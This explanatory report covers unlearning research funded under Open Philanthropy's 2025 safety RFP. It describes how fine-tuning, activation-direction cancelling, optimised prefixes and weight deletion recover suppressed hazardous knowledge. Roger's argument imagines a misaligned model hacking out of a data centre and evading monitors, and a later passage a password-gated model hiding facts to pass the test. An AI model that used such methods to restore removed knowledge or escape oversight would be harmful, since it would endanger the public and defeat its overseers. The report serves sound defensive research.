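# Robust unlearning research funded under Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for technical AI safety proposals

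## What did Open Philanthropy ask for, and why?

Robust unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained language model so thoroughly that someone with a copy of the model cannot recover the knowledge. It was one of 21 areas of technical AI safety research in Open Philanthropy's request for proposals (RFP), which Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro announced on 6 February 2025. Open Philanthropy is a philanthropic funder that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications merited it. Open Philanthropy's main worry was misalignment, the possibility that an AI system comes to pursue goals nobody gave it and harms people as a result.

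### Removal, deletion and refusal

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Whatever the model can recall about virology or French grammar is stored in the weights, but nobody can identify a single weight that holds a given fact. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. Most people who use a model never handle its weights, because they type into an interface while a company runs the model on its own machines. Someone with white-box access has the weights and can inspect them and retrain the model.

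Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Researchers usually use a forget set of text containing the knowledge they want to remove, and a retain set of text on which the model should perform as well as before.

The word "unlearning" has an older use, which still causes confusion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the current interest to about 2016 and to European data protection law, under which a person can demand that a company delete their personal data. If the company has trained a model on that data, there is a clean but very expensive remedy, because the target is a definite record. The company can delete the record and train a new model from scratch. Dangerous knowledge is usually scattered across many documents, most of them harmless, and a model can piece together what no single document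 contained. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose makers used no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw something very like him, because people's holiday photographs were in the training data.

The unlearning that Open Philanthropy asked for also differs from training a model to refuse, because it would remove the knowledge from the model. A model with refusal training declines a question about a dangerous pathogen, but the answer is still in the weights, and a user who finds the right phrasing may get it out. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression, and they observe that most of what researchers call unlearning in generative AI is suppression rather than removal.

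### A middling priority

The funder sorted its 21 areas into five clusters and put robust unlearning under "adversarial machine learning". Work in this cluster takes the form of a contest. A blue team tries to make an AI system obey some safety specification very reliably, and a red team then hunts for cases where the system breaks it. The other four areas in the cluster were

- inputs that lead models into competent misbehaviour,
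- "control evaluations", which test whether safeguards would hold if the AI were trying to sabotage its developers,
- backdoors, meaning hidden triggers for bad behaviour that researchers plant on purpose, and
- alternatives to adversarial training, the practice of training a model on the attacks that beat it.

All four had a star, the funder's mark for a favourite topic. Robust unlearning had neither a star nor a dagger, which Open Philanthropy used to warn applicants of a high bar. Eight of the 21 areas had stars and three had daggers, so unlearning was in the middle group of ten. This placement does not matter much, because Open Philanthropy admitted that the whole list leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators already knew, and said it was not a ranking of objective importance.

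Applicants could also propose unlearning research under "Applications of white-box techniques", a starred area that covered practical uses of interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Open Philanthropy's detailed guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists among those uses completely unlearning a piece of knowledge, more thoroughly than anyone could without insight into the model's internals. Applicants who proposed this had to compare their method with the strongest methods that don't use such insight.

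### Two motivations and a thief

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons to want unlearning, misuse and misalignment. Language models might enable more people to build biological weapons, and a developer could respond by removing a model's knowledge of virology. A developer could also remove a model's knowledge of how AI companies monitor their models, so that a model working against its overseers would have less information about the monitoring it had to evade.

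Neither reason alone shows why the knowledge has to be removed from the weights. A company that serves its model through an interface can instead train the model to refuse, filter questions and answers, close suspicious accounts, and fix weaknesses once somebody finds them. These defences can fail. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. But because attackers have to go through the company's interface, the company can monitor what they do and adapt its defences.

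Open Philanthropy named model theft as the threat that unlearning ought to address because a thief can run the weights on private hardware, without the company's filters or any account to close, and can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The only knowledge the thief cannot get from the model is knowledge the weights do not contain. Theft is a realistic threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from December 2026 that security reviews placed both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on the RAND Corporation's scale for protecting model weights. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs but does not reliably keep out skilled hackers who work for a government.

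Some developers publish their models' weights, so many adversaries will not need to steal them. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open-weight model cannot carry filters with it. Whoever runs the model has to add them, which a person with bad intentions won't do.

Concern about misalignment leads to the same standard for a different reason. A misaligned model can use any knowledge in its weights when it acts, including knowledge it refuses to share with users, so refusals do little to reduce the risk that the model itself will misuse that knowledge.

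### What counted as success

Open Philanthropy's one eligibility criterion was that applicants judge an unlearning method by whether an adversary with white-box access, but without the removed information, could recover that information. It preferred the test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), in which attackers train the model on some of the removed facts and are scored on others they were not given.

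The clause about the adversary's ignorance matters because anyone with a virology textbook can teach its contents to a model, and no unlearning method could be expected to stop that. The criterion requires only that adversaries can't get knowledge from the weights that they didn't already have. Someone who steals the model could still gather that knowledge from other sources, but stealing the model would no longer be enough to get it.

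This standard is stricter than the ones most of the field had used. Researchers had often counted a method as successful if the model stopped answering questions about the forget set, or if known jailbreaks failed. Open Philanthropy preferred the stricter standard because it distinguishes unlearning from ordinary safety training, and said that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information.

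Across all 21 areas Open Philanthropy offered applicants about a hundred example projects. Three of them concerned robust unlearning.

The most straightforward project was to run the test on methods that had not yet been tested this way. Open Philanthropy named four candidate papers on unlearning and "skill pruning", which removes the parts of a network that a skill depends on. This kind of project needs no new idea, and even a negative result would be informative.

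Another was to unlearn facts that the model had inferred rather than read. Suppose no training document states where a chemist grew up, but one names her school and an unrelated one mentions the town the school is in. The model may still be able to name the town. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, and it makes unlearning difficult because no document states the fact and could be put in the forget set. The real problem is similar, since a developer who deletes every explicit account of a dangerous procedure may leave behind information from which a model can infer it.

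The remaining project was to develop an interpretability-based method that scores well on the Deeb and Roger test. If researchers could find where and how a network stores a fact, they could target the fact directly instead of changing the model's answers, which might leave the knowledge in place.

### Roger's argument

For a fuller argument, the funder referred applicants to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024), an essay by Fabien Roger, who co-authored the test. Roger begins with misuse, arguing that if a model has memorised facts that help with biological weapons, removing those facts removes that danger. Most of the essay is about misalignment. Roger claims that a model that wanted to seize power would find it much harder to do so without certain knowledge.

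Some of that knowledge is very hard to work out from scratch. The main example is virology, which depends on experiments rather than reasoning, and facts about the model's own circumstances are similar. A capable model could probably rediscover other knowledge, such as the known classes of software vulnerability, given enough time to think. Roger thinks removing this knowledge still helps if the developer does at least basic monitoring of the model's written reasoning, because the model would have to rediscover it there. In one of his examples, a model tries to hack its way out of a data centre, but 90% of the vulnerabilities it remembers are fake and it can't tell which, so any attempt is likely to give it away.

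He adds that removal is fairly easy to check. Developers can fine-tune the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest, and a model would have trouble faking ignorance under that kind of training. Other ways of limiting what a model can draw on are harder to check.

Roger also describes the limits of unlearning. It cannot prevent the use of permitted knowledge for forbidden ends, since a model that helps students with hacking exercises can help criminals with the same techniques. It also cannot stop a model from rediscovering what it lost, or from reading it in a document that a user supplies. Rediscovery gets easier as models get more capable, so Roger expects unlearning to help during a critical period and to do nothing against radically superintelligent systems. If Roger is right, unlearning serves only the first of Open Philanthropy's two broad aims for the RFP, which were safety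 techniques for agents near human level and techniques that could scale to superintelligence.

### The overlap problem

The most serious objection is that useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Bogen and colleagues point out that the formulas of toxic molecules follow from an ordinary high-school curriculum, and nobody wants a model that knows no high-school chemistry. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removal may damage the useful knowledge next to the target. Removal also may not last, because a capability combines many pieces of knowledge and a model could rebuild it from the harmless pieces that remain. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the target there is a specific record. They also warn that a model that knows nothing about security flaws may be worse at avoiding them in the code it writes.

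The claim about damage now has direct experimental support. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, using the same data and architecture but varying how much the training procedure separated biology from everything else. They applied three standard unlearning methods to remove biology. At an equal level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost roughly four times as much of its other knowledge as the best-separated models under two of the methods, and about 1.3 times as much under the third, where the error ranges overlapped. The models lost more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects nearest to biology, than of other subjects.

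So overlap does make removal more damaging. But the same experiment gives some reason for hope, because the amount of overlap depended on how the models were trained, which a developer can change. The models had only 254 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured damage, not whether an attacker could recover the removed biology knowledge.

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from the overlap between hazardous and benign tasks. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the two share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, and proposes mapping the model's internal activity on benign questions to protect it during unlearning. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) doesn't try to remove the hazardous knowledge. Its method trains the model both to refuse a hazardous question and to predict the hazardous answer to it, so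 the knowledge stays in the model but is marked as hazardous. That may well suit a model behind an interface, but it can't meet the RFP's criterion, because someone who stole the model would still get the knowledge.

Roger responds to the overlap problem by arguing that a developer need not give everyone the same model. With good removal techniques, a company could train a single model and derive variants that have or lack particular bodies of knowledge. Security researchers would get the variant with knowledge of vulnerabilities, and most other users would lose little without that knowledge. This addresses much of the worry about damage, at least where the company can tell who its users are, which Roger concedes is often very difficult. It helps much less with capabilities that a model can rebuild from its remaining knowledge, and for those Roger falls back on monitoring. It also reintroduces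 the risk of theft, because the company must keep a complete version of the model somewhere, and a thief would target that version.

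## How is removal tested, and why did the methods of early 2025 fail?

Open Philanthropy's RFP cited three papers from 2024 to support its claim that existing unlearning methods fail. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked a model whose makers had tried to erase the Harry Potter books from it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) focused mainly on hazardous biology in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. In the third paper, Deeb and Roger set out the test that Open Philanthropy preferred.

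Most of the attacked methods belong to two families. The first, mainly gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the forget-set text less probable. The second, whose best-known member is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the network's internal activations. NPO and RMU are still standard; both are among the five methods in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

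### Making the text less probable

Developers train a language model to predict text. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly nudges the weights so that the words that really come next become more probable. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set. It minimises

forget loss = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

where x is a piece of text from the forget set, y is the text that comes after it, and p(y | x) is the probability the model currently gives to y after reading x.

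On its own, this wrecks the model. As p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, so the algorithm keeps pushing just as hard after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse: general performance quickly drops to zero and the model writes gibberish. Developers therefore usually add a term for ordinary training on the retain set:

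total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

retain loss = − average over the retain set of log p(y | x)

Here x and y come from the retain set, and the developer picks α to set how strongly training protects other knowledge. Researchers call gradient ascent with this extra term "gradient difference."

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO so that the push fades as the model forgets. Its forget loss is

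NPO forget loss = average over the forget set of (2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ), with r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same text, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The ratio r starts at 1 and falls during unlearning. Differentiating the loss shows that each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). That factor is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it is about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less likely, and the pushing all but stops. With β close to 0, the factor stays near 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

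Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. NPO was the first method to give reasonable results at forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods had struggled with a tenth. In pilot runs by Łucki and colleagues, NPO too collapsed on hazardous biology, a much broader target, so they added the same retain loss as above.

### Scrambling the activations

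*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU along with 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing real weapons knowledge, the experts who wrote the questions asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, and reviewers removed anything sensitive. WMDP is therefore a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model that scores near 25% probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into usable help.

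RMU acts on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token (a word or part of a word) and passes on to the next layer. Its loss again has two parts, which the developer adds together after multiplying the retain loss by α:

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

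In these formulas, h(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer, h₀(t) is the original model's activation at the same layer, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two activations. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and the constant c scales it up. The forget loss therefore pulls activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers have trouble processing, while the retain loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set and updated only three layers.

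On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although the model lost a good deal of harmless knowledge about virology and computer security. Li and colleagues also tried to recover the hazardous knowledge. Linear probes, simple classifiers used to read answers off the activations, did little better than guessing. On two sample questions, an automated search jailbroke a different model in under 50 steps, but that model's RMU version still gave gibberish after 2,500.

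Li and colleagues showed in their own experiments that fine-tuning could undo this apparent removal. They intended the protection for a company that serves a closed model through an interface.

### Why eight tests were not enough

Lynch and colleagues had already shown that how successful unlearning appears depends heavily on the choice of test. They studied "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B that its makers had fine-tuned on Harry Potter text with the specific names and terms replaced by generic ones. This method differs from gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The makers measured "familiarity", GPT-4's judgement of how well a model continues Harry Potter passages, on which the new model scored 77% below the original.

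The new model still showed less familiarity with Harry Potter than the original when Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, and jailbreaks raised its familiarity only modestly. However, it did about as well as the original on trivia questions and better on short-answer questions. Linear probes found the answers to easy questions in its activations as accurately as in the original's. The model's makers had tested it by measuring whether it used Harry Potter terms, which they had trained it to avoid.

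Another of the eight tests was fine-tuning the model on excerpts from the books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, its familiarity score was close to the original model's. This result is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning also teaches the model about Harry Potter, and the score can't separate what it had kept from what it had just learned.

### The Deeb and Roger test

Deeb and Roger remove this ambiguity by testing the model on facts that the attacker never had:

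1. The developer applies unlearning to a whole set of facts.
2. The testers split these facts at random into a training part, T, and a held-out part, V.
3. The attacker gets the unlearned model's weights and the facts in T, and tries to restore the lost knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this by fine-tuning the model on T.
4. The testers score the model on V.

Fine-tuning on T gets the model to answer questions on the subject again. If the answers to V are still in the weights, they tend to come back too; otherwise, the model has to guess.

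The reasoning works only if the facts are independent, so that no fact in V can be inferred from the facts in T. Suppose T gave the year a king came to the throne and V asked when his father, the previous king, died. A model with no memory of the death could infer the year, and the testers would mistake that inference for knowledge left in the weights. To prevent this, Deeb and Roger cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, because the set contains near-duplicates. They also generated random birthdays for invented people, where knowing one date doesn't help predict another. When they fine-tuned a model on some of these birthdays without having taught it the rest, its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

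The test approximates a formal definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and call the true answer Y. If θ stands for the model's weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, removal is complete when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would be no different in any predictable way. High accuracy on V shows that the mutual information is high. Accuracy near guessing suggests that it is low.

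Suppose, for example, that a model answers 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning, 30% after it, and 75% of the held-out questions after the attack. The attacker has restored 94% of the original accuracy (75/80). Unlearning removed 50 percentage points and the attacker regained 45, or 90% of the loss.

Deeb and Roger use the measure that gives 94% here, except that they divide by the accuracy the original model reaches on V after the same retraining, to account for any general benefit of retraining. With four-option questions, this ratio never gets near zero, because a model that had lost everything would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly. In the invented example, it would score 25/80, or 31%.

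### What the attackers recovered

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. In each run, the attacker trained the model on 628 facts and the testers scored it on 157 others. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. The attack always recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts the model had learned in its original training (dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and the filtered WMDP questions). Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, the attack recovered most of the dates.

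The results were different for the birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the attack recovered less than 35% of them, roughly what guessing would give, but after RMU it still recovered most of them. Deeb and Roger had first reported that the attack worked on the birthdays too, but their dataset contained duplicate names, and the result changed when they fixed it after a reviewer's question. Roger concluded that experiments on facts added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, probably make unlearning look more reliable than it is, though he had only one dataset to go on. This matters for NPO because its best-known results come from TOFU.

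Łucki and colleagues tested NPO, which Deeb and Roger did not. They compared it with RMU and ordinary refusal training on Zephyr-7B, and attacked each version in several ways. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
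| Cancelling one direction in the activations at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

The ten fine-tuning examples came from the retain set, which by design excludes the hazardous material, so they can't have taught the model the answers. Training on them still restored the RMU model to 96% of the original accuracy and the NPO model to 82%, recovering 92% and 66% of the accuracy each had lost. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered completely. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also found that retraining on harmless data undid RMU and an older method, LLMU.

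Open Philanthropy treated this fine-tuning as the same test as Deeb and Roger's. It is harder for the attacker, who is given none of the removed facts, but the attacker still succeeded.

### Suppressed knowledge

These results suggest that the methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it. The row on deleted weights is the clearest evidence. When Łucki and colleagues deleted 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, its score rose by 24 points. Deleting weights can't add knowledge of virology, so that knowledge must have been in the remaining weights, and the deleted ones were blocking it.

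Researchers know roughly how RMU's block works. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, found that on hazardous prompts the model adds a large, nearly constant vector to its activations, as the loss function would suggest, and that this noise makes its output incoherent. When they cancelled the noise, the model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. They took the unrecovered accuracy as a sign that some of the unlearning went deeper. But Łucki and colleagues later recovered all of the biology accuracy by cancelling a separate direction at each layer, so the deeper part was recoverable too, at least in biology.

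This probably happens because the loss functions reward a change in what the model predicts or computes on forget-set text, but don't measure whether the information is still stored. A small change that detects the subject and blocks the answer can satisfy them as well as erasure would, with less harm to the model's other abilities. RMU updates only three layers, so it leaves most of the network unchanged.

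NPO is a partial exception. It held up better than refusal training against all four attacks in the table, while RMU held up worse. Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in NPO, but it did more damage, cutting MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%. The ranking may depend on the attack. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that methods like NPO generally resist retraining on the removed subject better, while methods like RMU resist retraining on other subjects better.

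### Was it the right test to choose?

Open Philanthropy chose a stricter test than a battery like that of Lynch and colleagues, with safety training and model theft in mind. The history of RMU supports this choice, since it shows that an attack may fail only because nobody has tuned it yet. Li and colleagues' jailbreak search failed against RMU, but once Łucki and colleagues had adapted it, it produced the prefixes that raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

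One objection is that the test is too strict, since many people who might misuse a model don't know how to fine-tune one and may be unable to recover suppressed knowledge. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that information be hard enough to access, but they reply that researchers find this difficulty hard to measure and tend to overestimate it. Also, if a model's weights are stolen or published, one skilled person can restore the knowledge and share the restored model with others.

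The test is also incomplete, because a real attacker may have a few relevant papers, and a model that passes could perhaps relearn the whole subject from them quickly. Measuring how quickly is difficult too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) showed that some evaluations put so much new information into the model that they re-teach it, which can hide unlearning that worked. The test is also of little use for skills, because, as Deeb and Roger point out, nobody can easily divide an ability such as writing code into independent parts. Roger thinks the approach could still work for most skills, because they depend on facts such as the syntax of a programming language.

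For a funder, the test's most important limit is that passing it proves less than failing it. Deeb and Roger checked that their attack can find knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to be still stored. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. But the attack might still fail against a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network, or one that made the model hard to fine-tune at all. Roger gives the example of a model that recalls the hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. If such a model also resisted fine-tuning, it would pass the test with those facts still in its weights. The rules therefore let the attacker use any means, not just fine-tuning. Roger doubts that the problem will arise,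 because he thinks it is "hopeless" to make a model resist fine-tuning by a well-resourced attacker who has the weights.

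## Who received grants, and what have they produced?

Applicants to the RFP began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks, and invited the applicants it liked to send a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call were usually enough. Larger grants took more discussion, and Open Philanthropy hoped to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for applicants asked to revise and resubmit. Open Philanthropy also considered other late applications until then, but set a high bar for them.

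Two unlearning grants are on public record, both from May 2025 and both for two years. Carnegie Mellon received $584,108 for Virginia Smith and Steven Wu to develop robust unlearning techniques, according to *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025), a page from Good Ventures, which funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. The second grant went to Sijia Liu at Michigan State University, working with Shiyu Chang and Mingyi Hong. Hong's group, OptimAI Lab (2025), announced it under the title "Invariance in LLM Unlearning" but didn't state the amount. The $484,000 figure comes from a third-party listing of grants, so it is less certain.

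The grants total $1,068,108, about 2.7% of the planned $40 million. An equal split among the 21 areas would have given unlearning $1.9 million. For comparison, Good Ventures lists a single $1.1 million grant to the AI safety lab Redwood Research for collaborations related to the same RFP. The 2.7% is only a rough estimate of unlearning's share because the RFP's final total does not appear to be public, the funder's grants database may be incomplete, and some interpretability grants may also have paid for unlearning research.

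### Carnegie Mellon's attacks and benchmarks

Smith and Wu had already shown how easily unlearning can be reversed. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024), they and their co-authors retrained unlearned models on text that did not contain the answers. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, applied unlearning, and then retrained it on excerpts without any sentence that mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger", after which the model could name Hermione Granger again. Another experiment tested whether a model could recover the titles of books by invented authors after retraining on text that never mentioned those titles.

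When the unlearning was shallow, these attacks recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time. They worked less well after heavier unlearning, and in the experiment on invented authors, success fell when the attackers retrained for more than 40 steps. The study came out four months before Deeb and Roger's and also scored attackers on information they had not been given. Hu and colleagues deliberately used related facts, whereas Deeb and Roger looked for independent ones, but Hu and colleagues first checked that the retraining text alone was not enough to infer the answers.

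The same group had also argued that standard benchmarks overstate how well unlearning methods work, because the questions a model should fail look nothing like the ones it should still answer. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), released in June 2025, is a benchmark based on this criticism. Real questions can be of both kinds. For example, someone may ask whether Botox helps with migraines, but botulinum toxin is also a potential weapon. One of BLUR's tests puts a forget-set question and a harmless question in the same prompt. On Harry Potter and on a dataset about famous people, this typically cut the overlap between the unlearned model's answer to the harmless question and the original model's by a factor of two to three.

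BLUR also includes retraining text at three levels of relevance. After NPO was used to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge, the model's answers scored 0.08 for word overlap with the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining raised the score to 0.26 with loosely related text, 0.17 with general college biology and 0.15 with Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. The unlearned model often wrote gibberish, so part of the increase may only reflect a return to ordinary English. The extra gain from related text is better evidence that knowledge had survived.

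Plain gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods on BLUR. That is useful, but the grant was for developing techniques, and BLUR tests them. BLUR also appeared only a month after the award, and its main text acknowledges no funder. It is unclear what the grant has produced at Carnegie Mellon since then.

### Michigan State's sharpness-aware method

Liu's group had been working on defences. In February 2025, the month of the RFP, Chongyu Fan, Liu, Hong and others published a method based on sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing technique for training models that tolerate small changes to their weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains the reasoning. NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, a narrow valley in which a small push to the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. The SAM version therefore minimises

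total loss = [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ)] + α × retain loss(θ)

where δ is a change to the weights θ, and ρ limits how large that change can be. In each training step, the algorithm looks for the small change that would do most to bring the knowledge back, then adjusts the weights so that the model would still have forgotten after that change. An attacker's fine-tuning is also a change to the weights, so the model should withstand it if it is small. Nothing in the formula protects against changes larger than ρ, and a thief with the weights can fine-tune for as long as they like.

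### How invariant unlearning works

The grant's title suggests a different idea, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in June 2025 in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. Companies often fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose after unlearning, which can accidentally undo the unlearning. ILU is meant to prevent this.

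ILU uses an idea from invariant risk minimization, a 2019 method for training models that still work when circumstances change. An image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Invariant risk minimization trains the model on several environments and requires the same final classifier to be the best possible one in all of them, which discourages the model from relying on clues, such as grass, that only work in some. This requirement is difficult to enforce exactly, so the practical version uses a penalty instead. If a classifier is the best possible, adjusting it slightly won't reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss is zero. The penalty applies to any slope that isn't zero.

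Wang and colleagues treat a later fine-tuning task as one of these environments. They minimise

total loss = unlearning loss + λ × (slope of ℓ(w ∘ θ; D) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The unlearning loss comes from NPO or RMU and includes its retain term. D is a dataset for a fine-tuning task, ℓ is the ordinary training loss on it, and w ∘ θ is the model with its output multiplied by a number w. Because w stays at 1, the model's output doesn't change. The slope measures how much the loss on D would change if w moved slightly, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

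Training goes as follows:

1. Compute the unlearning loss on text from the forget and retain sets.
2. Compute the slope on a batch of 48 examples from D.
3. Square the slope, multiply it by λ, add it to the unlearning loss, and update the weights to reduce the total.

For D, Wang and colleagues mainly used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Adding two more datasets did not improve the results further, and using the forget set as D worked less well, probably because the penalty then works against the unlearning. A large λ weakens the forgetting, while a small one gives little protection.

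ILU is fairly fast because it never simulates an attacker's fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B it took 118 minutes, compared with 15 for NPO alone and 7,442 for TAR, an earlier method that does simulate tampering. ILU and TAR were equally robust to unrelated fine-tuning.

Why ILU works is less clear. The ILU models learned the new tasks about as well as the original model did, which suggests that ILU doesn't work by leaving later fine-tuning with nothing to improve and so no reason to change the weights. A zero slope is also a weak requirement. If w multiplies the scores that the model gives to possible next words, the slope is zero whenever the model's overall confidence on D is about right, even if the model is bad at the task.

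Wang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They measured the cosine of the angle between the direction in which unlearning moved the weights and the direction in which later fine-tuning moved them. A cosine of −1 would mean that fine-tuning moved the weights in exactly the opposite direction to unlearning, and 0 would mean that it moved them at a right angle. The cosine was −0.41 for NPO, so fine-tuning partly reversed the change made by unlearning, and 0.09 for ILU. This describes the difference well but doesn't explain how the penalty produces it.

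### Does ILU meet the RFP's criterion?

The best-known result is a 23% average improvement in robustness over RMU. Wang and colleagues removed WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model separately on six ordinary tasks, including maths problems, news classification and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They scored robustness as one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, averaged over three points during fine-tuning. RMU scored 0.42 and RMU with ILU scored 0.65, so the 23% is a difference in percentage points. ILU used only the maths problems in training, and the gain was about as large on the other five tasks.

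They also tried a relearning attack, fine-tuning the models once on 60 random samples from the forget set. The table shows both sets of results, converted to percent accuracy on the biology questions. The original model scored 64%, and guessing would give 25%. The last column shows how much of the accuracy lost through unlearning came back after the attack.

| Method | After unlearning | During unrelated fine-tuning | After relearning attack | Loss restored by attack |
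|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 64 | 100% |
| RMU + ILU | 32 | 35 | 46 | 44% |
| RMU + SAM | 34 | not reported | 40 | 20% |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 63 | 94% |
| NPO + ILU | 44 | 44 | 50 | 30% |
| NPO + SAM | 44 | not reported | 46 | 10% |

Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks fits the wording of the RFP's criterion, because the person doing it has the weights and lacks the removed information. Open Philanthropy had accepted Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmless text as a test of the same kind. But the criterion concerns what an adversary could recover, and someone who wanted a model's knowledge of virology would be unlikely to train it on film reviews. ILU's main tests show that it prevents accidental recovery. That is valuable to a company that fine-tunes its own models, but the tests are weak evidence that ILU would stop a thief from recovering the information.

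The relearning attack is closer to the RFP's aims, and ILU did much worse against it. Against ILU with RMU, the attack restored 44% of the lost accuracy. Against ILU with NPO, it restored only 30%, but that version had removed less in the first place, and the model still answered 44% of the questions correctly before the attack.

Neither experiment follows Deeb and Roger's test. Wang and colleagues did not separate the facts given to the attacker from independent facts used for scoring, so some of the 60 samples may have contained answers, which would make ILU look worse than it is. But one pass over 60 samples is a much lighter attack than Deeb and Roger's. On this evidence, ILU doesn't meet the criterion. Wang and colleagues list stronger protection against relearning attacks as future work.

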